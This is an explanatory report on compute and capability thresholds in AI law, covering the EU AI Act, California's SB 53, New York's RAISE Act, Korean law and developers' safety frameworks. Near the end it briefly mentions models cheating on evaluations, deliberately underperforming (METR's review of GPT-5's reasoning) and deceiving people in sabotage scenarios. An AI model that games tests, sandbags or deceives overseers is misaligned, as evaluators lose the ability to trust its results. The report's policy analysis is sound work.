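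A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires transparency and has been in force since 1 January 2026. The lower of its two tiers covers any "frontier developer", a company that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The statute defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad set of data, designed to produce general output and adaptable to many different tasks. Frontier developers must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

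The higher tier covers "large frontier developers", which also had more than $500 million in revenue, including that of their affiliates, in the previous calendar year. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. California would require the report but not the plan from a start-up with $100 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. It would require neither from a retailer with $100 billion in revenue and no such model.

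For the lower tier, 10²⁶ is close to a hard trigger. A developer could argue that its model is not a foundation model, but this would help the maker of a giant weather model and not the maker of a chatbot. Showing that a model above the threshold is harmless does not exempt its developer. The higher tier requires a developer to meet both the compute threshold and a revenue threshold, which is a company-based trigger.

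New York's RAISE Act originally had more conditions than California's law but later adopted California's. The version the governor signed in December 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of compute. It also covered models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output, if the compute for the smaller model cost more than $5 million. It applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on compute for frontier models, and it exempted accredited universities doing research, according to a summary published by JD Supra.

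Amendments to New York's RAISE Act in 2026 removed its tests based on spending. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the state adopted California's definition of covered models, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes a $500 million revenue test for large developers, the same as California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. The Act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, a condition that any widely available chatbot will meet. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

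These changes removed the Act's separate treatment of distilled models. Distillation can produce a capable small model with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The original Act would have covered some of these models once their compute cost reached $5 million, but the amended Act covers them only if they pass 10²⁶ operations themselves.

Both states count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the compute for the original training run, but neither has an equivalent of the EU's one-third test. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) advises that companies which only use, host or build applications on other people's models are not frontier developers in New York. It is less clear whether a company is a frontier developer if it takes an openly available model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and adds 2 × 10²⁵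 of its own. The total exceeds the threshold, but the company supplied less than a fifth of the compute.

In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill also sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but crossing it would automatically have much more serious consequences. Developers above the threshold would have to take part in a federal testing programme before they could release a model.

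South Korea uses the same threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP, but only as one of three conditions. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves the figure to a presidential decree. The system must also use the most advanced technology and pose a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights. A Korean developer over the threshold can therefore dispute the other two conditions, which require the kind of judgment that a number is supposed to avoid.

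| Law or bill | Compute figure | What the figure does | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Rebuttable presumption | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | 10²³ | Non-binding indicator, joined with a test of what the model produces | In use |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological data | Hard trigger | Revoked January 2025 |
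| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ | Joint condition, with cost | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Near-hard trigger for basic duties; joint condition, with revenue, for the rest | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | As in California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | 10²⁶ | Hard trigger | Introduced September 2025 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ | Joint condition, with advanced technology and serious risk | In force |

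At fourfold growth a year, the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP reached the largest models about 20 months before the American states' threshold of 10²⁶ would have. The difference lasts longer for companies behind the leaders. A developer that never trains a model above 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP may have extra duties in Europe for as long as that threshold stands, but none under the American state laws.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

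Heim and Koessler's argument for compute begins with scaling laws. These formulas, which researchers have fitted to the results of many training runs, describe how a model's errors in predicting text fall as its developer adds compute. Models that make fewer such errors also tend to be better at useful tasks, and some of the abilities involved can be used to cause harm, as when a thief uses a program that finds security holes for a bank's engineers. More capable models also attract more users, who rely on them more heavily, so the models' mistakes do more damage.

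Each step in this argument is weaker than the one before. The Institute for Law & AI's article describes the link between compute and prediction errors as fairly smooth, and the link between compute and practical abilities as much less so. Early models in OpenAI's GPT-3 series got almost no arithmetic right until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when their scores jumped. Some researchers think such jumps come from the way the tests are marked, because a nearly correct answer scores nothing. But according to the article, all-or-nothing marking is often appropriate, since what matters about a self-driving car, for example, is whether it crashes.

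These surprises make compute a poor predictor of what a particular model will do, but they are also a reason to use it. If dangerous abilities can appear without warning as models grow, a regulator will want to know about the largest models before anyone has found out what they can do. Compute can be estimated at that stage because a developer has to reserve chips and arrange electricity months ahead, whereas nobody can yet count the model's users.

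Compute is also inexpensive to calculate, and developers cannot easily avoid a threshold by using less of it, because with a given design and training method, less compute produces a less capable and therefore less concerning model. This argument weakens as methods improve, since developers can then get the same ability from less compute. Heim and Koessler regard such improvements as gradual progress across the field, not evasion. That is a fair description of motives, but a regulator would still miss the model.

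High thresholds also exclude most people from regulation. The shopkeeper's ice-cream spreadsheet falls many orders of magnitude below 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take about 22 million chip-hours on A100 chips running at 40 per cent of their rated speed. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that is about $45 million. Newer chips would reduce the cost considerably, but it would still be far more than a student or a typical university laboratory could afford.

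The paper and the article both accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for danger. They recommend it as a first filter, to decide which developers must notify the government and examine their models closely. They say the developer's further duties should depend mostly on the results of that examination. Heim and Koessler would allow some precautions to start at the compute threshold, as long as the developer can drop them if testing shows they are unnecessary.

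On the whole, the laws follow this advice. Crossing 10²⁵ in the EU leads to an evaluation, and how much the provider must do to reduce risks depends on the results. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would go further by stopping a release until the developer had complied with the testing programme. The agreement between scholars and legislators is not entirely independent evidence, because some of the same people advised both. Heim, for example, also worked on *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's research service.

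### Who reads the meter

Another advantage Heim and Koessler list is that outsiders can check how much compute a developer used. A company that rents chips to a developer knows how many it supplied and for how long, so it can confirm the total without learning how the model works. The check could work much like an electricity bill, which shows how much power a factory used but not what it made.

The laws now in force make little use of compute records kept by anyone other than the developer. In the EU, the provider calculates its own compute and reports it to the Commission. In California and New York, the developer determines whether it has passed 10²⁶ operations. Executive Order 14110 would have given the American government a second source by requiring reports on large clusters, but that requirement ended with the order. Some of the biggest developers, including Google, Meta and xAI, also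 train models in their own data centres, where no outside operator keeps a record.

There is no agreed way to measure training compute, according to the Institute for Law & AI's article. The Commission can set methods for measuring and calculating it, under a provision reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, and its AI Office can demand information from a provider it doubts. Until independent checks become routine, outsiders are in much the same position as the people under the drone at the Wyton kennels, who could only guess at the height its pilot knew.

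Accurate counts would matter more if governments banned training above a compute threshold, as several proposed international agreements would. A draft treaty published in 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher. Llama 3 70B, which is below every threshold for general-purpose models in the table except the 10²³ indicator, would have been illegal under the draft treaty but could have used about 160 times as much compute under Aguirre's cap. Miscounting by a factor of two and a half near the Californian threshold would mean some paperwork for a developer, but near either of these caps it could stop the training run.

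## How well compute thresholds fit the risk

Like a speed limit, a compute threshold can be over-inclusive or under-inclusive, but both of its errors tend to grow over time. Developers keep training larger models, so more models exceed any fixed threshold. They also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so models with that ability increasingly fall below the threshold.

### How many models will pass

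At the end of 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, only four notable models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast how many would follow, using a database kept by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development.

They began with the total compute used for AI each year. One earlier study estimated growth of 3.4-fold a year, while the database suggested 6.3-fold. They gave the lower figure three times the weight of the higher one, giving about 4.1-fold. They then assumed that 40 per cent of this compute would go into training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in the two years after that. The rest would go on experiments and running finished models.

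Finally, Kumar and Manning divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In the past, about 90 per cent of training compute had gone to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest, and most of the rest to models in the next tenfold band down. A program drew random model sizes from each band until that band's compute ran out, then counted the models above each threshold. They ran it 1,000 times with varying assumptions. The ranges below contain the middle 90 per cent of the results.

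| By the end of | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP, median (90% range) | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP, median (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

These totals are cumulative, and each year adds more models than the year before. On the median figures, 22 models passed 10²⁵ in 2025 and 48 will pass it in 2028.

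Kumar and Manning tested the method on the years 2020 to 2023, and the true counts always fell inside its ranges. The test was easy because they had fitted the method to data from the same years. Also, only 2023 had any models to count for the EU's threshold.

Epoch's later count is a better check on the forecast. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* put the number of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP at over 30 in June 2025, and Epoch's fuller list names 33. That is almost exactly halfway between the forecast's medians for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. Epoch found that about two new models a month passed the threshold during 2024. At that pace, the total would reach about 70 by December 2026, close to the forecast of 77.

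Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that around 30 models would exceed 10²⁶, the threshold in California and New York, by the start of 2027, and over 200 by the start of 2030. Its 2027 figure is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but both forecasts rely on the same database. Epoch's less likely scenarios for 2027 ranged from 10 models to 80.

Even the number of existing models above 10²⁵ FLOP is uncertain, because many developers do not publish their training compute. Epoch identified 22 more models that it thought were below the threshold but could not confidently rule out. For some models, it had to estimate compute from test scores. When Epoch tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. In that trial, the method put Llama 3 70B at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the EU's threshold, although training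 the model took only 6.3 × 10²⁴.

These counts also do not show how many models the EU will regulate. They include models never offered in Europe and leave out modified versions, a few of which could count as new models under the EU's rules.

### When is a covered model one too many?

A rising count doesn't prove that a threshold covers too many models. If all 165 models could help someone attack a power grid, a regulator would want to know about all of them.

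The EU's threshold, however, is a proxy for how a model compares with the most advanced ones, and some models above it are far behind them. Nine of the 33 on Epoch's list took less than 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, by its estimates, including a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco and an early one from the French company Mistral. The largest training run known to Epoch AI in September 2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶, at least 25 times as much as any of those nine. Companies with models near the threshold can try to rebut the presumption, but Commission staff have to read each argument. According to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), the evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began. On the median forecast, there will be about two models above the threshold for each staff member by the end of 2026, and more than four by the end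 of 2028.

Kumar and Manning also examined a threshold that moves with the largest training run. For example, a regulator could look up the largest existing model every three months and apply extra duties to any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. They forecast that this would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, whereas the number covered by a fixed threshold would keep climbing. Their 90 per cent ranges are wide, running from 6 models to 35.

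With Grok 4 as the largest model, the moving threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Of the 25 models on Epoch's list that have a numerical estimate, six reach that level. Companies would know the threshold at the start of each quarter, so they could still plan around it.

The regulator would have to know the size of the largest run, though, and its developer may keep that secret. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so it had been the largest *known* run for more than a year when Epoch made its statement. Somebody had quite possibly trained a larger model by then without disclosing the compute.

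A threshold that moves with the frontier also has a problem of principle. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a moving threshold would rise tenfold in about 17 months. If a model needed safety tests, its equal trained a year and a half later would need none, although it could do just as much damage. Kumar and Manning accept that the choice depends on where the danger comes from. Following the frontier makes sense if the worry is abilities that nobody has seen before, but if the worry is one particular ability, such as designing a pathogen, it does not matter how many better models exist.

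### The same ability for less compute

Suppose a model needs 10²⁶ FLOP to acquire some dangerous ability, and a legislature sets its threshold there. If the compute needed for that ability halves every year, a developer will need only 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP after three years, an eighth of the original amount. A model trained with that much compute would have the same dangerous ability but fall well below the threshold. A few months later, such a model would fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP too.

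*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports studies in which the compute needed for a given level of ability fell by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year, which is faster than halving. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed a ban on large training runs. That ban would be harder to enforce if the compute needed fell faster.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years | After three years | Time to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ |
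|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 3 years 4 months |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 2 years 1 month |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 7 months |

The 60-fold rate is hard to believe over three years. At the chip prices used earlier for the EU's threshold, it would cut the cost of a training run from about $450 million to about $2,000. Some abilities may briefly become cheaper that fast. But even at the threefold rate, the compute needed to match a model trained at the American threshold would fall below the European one in little more than two years.

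The savings come from better data, training methods and designs. *Beyond FLOPs*, an article by the Cravath lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, gives the example of Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard language models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. Under the usual formula, training a model of the same size on a sixth as many tokens takes a sixth of the compute.

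Gains in training efficiency make it harder to correct a threshold. To keep the number of covered models steady as the frontier advances, a regulator has to multiply the threshold by about five each year, on Epoch's figure. To keep covering the same ability, it has to divide the threshold by at least three each year. After two years, the first threshold would be 25 times the original and the second at most a ninth of it, a gap of at least 225 times. A regulator with only one threshold must therefore decide whether to prioritize the newest abilities or older ones that now take less compute to reach.

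Some developers may also deliberately keep a model below a threshold.

### Learning by trial and from other models

Researchers worked out the scaling laws when training a language model mainly meant pre-training it. Reinforcement learning has made the relationship between compute and ability less regular. A developer gives the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or coding exercises. The model makes many attempts, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make successful approaches more likely. Using compute this way may improve the model's coding far more than using the same amount to train on more web pages, but do little for its knowledge of history.

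The European and American laws count this compute towards their thresholds, but two models with the same total can now have quite different abilities, depending on how their developers divided it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of a proxy that went wrong. Pre-training compute was an early way to decide which models to regulate, but reinforcement learning and the compute used to run models later became more important.

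The effect shows up in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first "reasoning models", which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. The best score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training. Epoch gives a single growth rate for training compute since 2020, so a matching jump in training compute does not seem to have caused the faster progress. The index cannot show how much of the gain came from the new training and how much from letting models work longer on each question.

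Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI, by contrast, pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Training Grok 4 took more than three times the compute that Epoch estimates for Claude Opus 4, though Epoch calls that estimate speculative. Some observers suspected that xAI lacked its rivals' improvements in method.

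Distillation also weakens the link, because the smaller model learns from a larger one's answers. Most of the compute behind those answers went into training the larger model, and the smaller model's total does not include it. The EU counts the compute used to generate the answers, but this is small by comparison. If Llama 3.1 405B wrote 100 billion tokens of training text, that would take about 8 × 10²² FLOP, or roughly a fifth of 1 per cent of the compute used to train the model itself. Distillation is an ordinary commercial technique, because small models are cheaper to run.

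### Compute spent after training

A trained model uses compute every time it answers. At two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens. Its user can get a better answer by using more compute. For a hard problem, the model might make 1,000 separate attempts, each with 100,000 tokens of working, from which a program picks the best. That would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is 100,000 times as much as the short answer but only about 1/300,000 of the 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP needed to train such a model on 10 trillion tokens.

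A model below a threshold may, given enough time to work, solve problems that otherwise require a model above it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that an ability needing 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might need only 10²⁴ in one that makes repeated attempts. The cost of the extra attempts is falling quickly. Epoch found that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance had fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level.

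In a paper dated September 2026, Ansari found that no existing regime imposes duties based on compute used at run time. He compared only the EU's AI Act, the revoked American executive order and a voluntary British code, but the finding also holds for the Californian, New York and South Korean laws, whose thresholds count only training compute.

There are reasons to leave run-time compute out. A company trains a model in a single large project and can count the operations, while millions of customers use run-time compute in small amounts. Ansari points out that monitoring their requests would raise privacy problems that monitoring a training run does not. He examined twenty ways of monitoring or controlling models in use and found that companies already sell or operate the basic technology for fifteen of them. He found none adequate against a state that runs the models itself.

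The gap is also narrower than it might seem, because run-time compute helps large models too. Developers already have to assess models above the threshold, and a good assessment gives a model plenty of time to work. Models below the threshold are harder to deal with, because perhaps no one has to test them. Barnett notes that giving these models dangerous amounts of run-time compute might require a large data centre, which would be easier to monitor than a desktop computer.

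### Small models with one dangerous skill

A general chatbot uses its training compute to learn dozens of languages, as well as law, cookery and programming. A protein model uses all of its compute to learn about proteins, so it can become very good at designing them with far less compute than a chatbot uses. Epoch looked for biology models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and found none. The main European and American thresholds therefore miss every known biological model, however dangerous it might be, much as the 500-foot rule missed small drones.

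Regulators can deal with this by setting a lower threshold for biology, as the revoked executive order did at 10²³. A US Treasury rule in force since January 2025, which restricts investment in Chinese AI companies, does the same. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn report that it prohibits certain deals involving models above 10²⁵ FLOP, or above 10²⁴ if the developer trained the model mainly on biological sequences. California's law has no biological threshold, and a pure protein model would fall outside its definition of a foundation model even at 10²⁷. When Governor Newsom vetoed California's earlier bill, SB 1047, he warned that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as the large ones it covered, or more so.

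European law may offer another way to cover models below the compute threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, because the criteria for designation include the type of data a model takes in and produces. That argument works only if ESM3 is a general-purpose model, and the Commission's reason for excluding a weather model seems to apply to a protein model too. The paper therefore establishes only the weaker claim that falling below the compute threshold doesn't by itself rule out designation.

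A lower threshold would cover more models that pose little risk. At the earlier chip prices, 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $4.5 million and 10²³ about $450,000, which a well-funded university group could afford. Many such groups design enzymes or vaccines that threaten nobody. Brundage and colleagues suggest several thresholds, one for general ability and the others for particular kinds of risk. A model that met any one of them would be covered.

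### Hooker's critique and the first-filter reply

In 2024 Sara Hooker, who then led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, published one of the best-known critiques of compute thresholds. As Ansari summarises it, she called them shortsighted because they ignore how people can improve a model's performance when they run it. She said they also assume a stable relationship between training compute and ability, which the evidence did not support, and she argued that more compute does not reliably mean more risk. The clearest evidence for her point about improving performance at run time came a few months later, with the first reasoning models.

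Defenders of thresholds could already answer with Heim and Koessler's argument that compute is only a first filter. Kumar and Manning repeat this argument, and Ansari finds that it has become the common position among researchers, who want other safeguards alongside the threshold.

This reply works much better for over-coverage than for gaps. If the filter picks out a harmless model, the next stage can clear it, though this takes some paperwork and officials' time. But a dangerous model that the filter misses may never be examined at all. The EU can partly remedy this by designating models below the threshold, if it learns of them. California's law gives officials no similar power.

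Later evidence supports Hooker's claim that the relationship is unstable, but it does not show that compute has become useless. Epoch can estimate a model's compute from its test scores to within a factor of 2.2 on average, which would be impossible if compute and ability were unrelated. However, Epoch got that accuracy by comparing models of similar efficiency, and it does not use the method for reasoning models because they may follow a different pattern. Compute is therefore a reasonable guide to which models are more capable within one generation and type, but a poor guide across generations or types. It is also little help in close cases near a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If one model took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another took 1.2 × 10²⁵, the difference is too small to show which is more dangerous.

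## Capability thresholds

Training compute is a poor guide to danger when models differ in type or generation. The obvious alternative is a capability threshold, a level of demonstrated ability above which extra duties apply. For example, if the threshold is the ability to help a science graduate make a nerve agent, a developer whose model has that ability must take precautions whether it trained the model with 10²⁴ FLOP or 10²⁷.

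A risk threshold instead limits the combination of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. A regulator might, for example, refuse any model that adds more than a one-in-100,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. A model able to help with such an attack could still meet the limit if its developer's safeguards stopped nearly everyone who tried. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear reactors use limits like this, but engineers in those fields can estimate risk from decades of failure records, and nobody has such records for AI-assisted weapons. California's SB 53 sets a figure for severity but not for likelihood. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

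A benchmark score is a model's result on a fixed set of tasks. If a model answers 90 per cent of a set of virology questions correctly, somebody still has to judge whether a person using it could grow a virus. The questions may leave out the hardest part, which is often the practical work.

### From a named danger to a safeguard

The large developers set their own capability thresholds in voluntary safety frameworks, starting from a specific danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a threshold for basic weapons. A model crosses it if it could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. A separate threshold covers novel weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A model crosses that threshold if a well-funded team could use the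 model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only a few hundred.

Anthropic's threshold for sabotage depends on how a model is used as well as what it can do. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that can act alone and deceive people well enough to make catastrophic sabotage plausible. The same model could be above the threshold at a company that uses it to help train its successors but below it at one that uses it to answer customers' emails. Anthropic's remaining threshold covers the automation of research, above all research on AI.

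OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, for each kind of danger. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but not in AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework sets them for weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and automated AI research, among other dangers.

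The developer then chooses tests. It cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so it uses harmless tasks that need similar skills. It should also decide what result would count as crossing the threshold, ideally before anyone sees the results. Developers are weakest at this step. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will be decisive, and relies instead on a strong written argument that the model is safe. Such an argument can use evidence that no single test would capture, but a threshold without a stated score is more like a general standard than a fixed limit.

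Finally, the developer adds safeguards. For basic weapons, Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous material, and exempts some trusted users from them. It pays outsiders to look for ways around the classifiers. It also protects the model's parameters from theft, since a thief could run a stolen copy without the classifiers.

Developers can rewrite these frameworks, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, the company could release a model if it was well below the thresholds or if the required safeguards were in place. In February 2026 Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it no longer promises to follow the recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set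 the pace. That may be true, but any company could use the same argument to excuse itself from pausing. Anthropic would prefer that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

OpenAI now considers its original safety framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. That framework would have required OpenAI to stop developing any model still rated Critical after safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages even though the model's hacking ability met the company's Critical threshold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026).

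### One model under two names

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released a single model as two products. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). No compute threshold could distinguish the two products, because they have the same training compute.

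When Fable's safeguards flag a question, most applications send it to a less capable model, which is Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page. The test scores on that page give an idea of what the safeguards hold back. Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6 per cent on rediscovering known software flaws and 85.1 per cent on a protein-design task. Opus 5.5, a less capable model, scored 81.3 and 82.6 per cent with its safeguards off. It therefore has much of the same ability, and Anthropic requires security teams to apply for its advanced cyber abilities too.

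In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Mythos Preview was too capable for general release, and gave it only to a few partners for defensive security work. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) reported that a public version, Fable 5, followed less than three months later. Its biology safeguards blocked too many harmless questions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by August Anthropic had cut the blocks by about 85 per cent, though it still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could also help someone make a weapon. A safeguard, like a threshold, can cover too much, but the company could correct this one without waiting for a legislature.

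Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its novel-weapons threshold. In one test, participants had 16 hours to use the model on a research task about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. Thirteen of the 16 participants thought they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

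The time saved nearly doubled from one model to the other, but the plans remained impractical, so these measures support different conclusions. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision but wanted to know what higher number would have changed it. He called such judgments "a function of vibes", though he thought most of them turned out well. If Anthropic had set the threshold in advance, for instance at a feasibility score of 6, outsiders could have checked the decision.

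### How far the law relies on ability

None of the European, American and Korean laws with compute thresholds sets a level of dangerous ability at which duties begin. The EU's AI Act comes closest with its definition of systemic risk, but that definition compares a model with the most advanced ones, and a model that falls behind them could still help someone make a weapon.

The laws encourage companies to write their own capability thresholds. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must define tiers of risk by what their models can do. California requires large frontier developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic capabilities, but lets them choose what those thresholds are. Which companies must do this depends on their compute and revenue. OpenAI accordingly has a *Frontier Governance Framework* that follows the legal compute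 thresholds and a separate *Preparedness Framework* that does not depend on them.

### Why measure ability at all?

Capability thresholds are attractive mainly because they target what legislators are worried about. Unlike compute thresholds, they do not need lowering as training methods improve. The ordinary-use test has a similar advantage, since courts could apply it to drones without choosing a new height.

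OpenAI described Luna as the fastest and most cost-efficient of its three GPT-5.6 models, yet treated it as High capability in the same areas as Sol, the flagship. A law covering only the largest models might have missed Luna. Capability thresholds also let a developer match precautions to the danger. All three models needed safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, but none needed the safeguards for self-improvement.

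These advantages depend on someone measuring the ability correctly and early enough to act on the result.

### Results that arrive late

A developer can test a model only once it exists, and by then the developer has spent the money to build it and the model can be stolen. As a precaution, an early version of Anthropic's policy included a sixfold buffer, so that tests would give a warning some way before models became dangerous. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) keeps a 2024 admission that its tests in one area were not designed to establish this buffer, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence.

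Another precaution is to plan as though each new model might reach the threshold, as OpenAI was doing by December 2025 for its High capability level (Coulton 2025, *OpenAI*). A regulator could also use compute to decide which models to test, as Heim and Koessler proposed, and have evaluators ready before training ends.

Anthropic has gone further and declared a threshold met based on a forecast. Its automated-research threshold is met if either its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a normal year, which together is equivalent to 9 times the compute. Doubled speed therefore requires an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year.

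On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, said the model itself had not met it. Both statements can be true. Research speeds up before benchmark scores do, so a company that waits for the scores may act too late.

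Earlier evidence had put the company very close to the threshold. In August Anthropic estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures. In Anthropic's example, that would mean a 76-fold gain, compared with 81-fold at a factor of 2, and research progress probably can't be measured that finely. METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

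A developer that acts on forecasts avoids acting too late, but its decision is harder to check. Anthropic has not named the future models it has in mind or said how much acceleration it expects from them. It also redacted forecasts that METR had seen, so METR could not share them.

### Tests that miss abilities

A test can understate what a model can do. Suppose a model solves a hacking problem on one attempt in ten. A test that allows a single attempt will record a 10 per cent success rate, but an attacker who can make 20 independent attempts, and can tell when one has worked, will succeed with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had not let the model make several attempts or reason step by step. It thought the risk of serious underestimation was low, and began to track such gaps.

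A model might also do badly on purpose. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning and concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. METR also found many cases of cheating through this review. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers to a checklist about the model made METR more confident that the results were not misleading, though this evidence came from the developer. METR expected to need considerable further work as models improved.

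Older tests have the opposite weakness. The best models now get nearly everything right, so the tests cannot separate a strong model from a much stronger one. By August 2026 this was true of Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had already written in February that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed its research threshold, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. In June it found the novel-weapons decision much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models.

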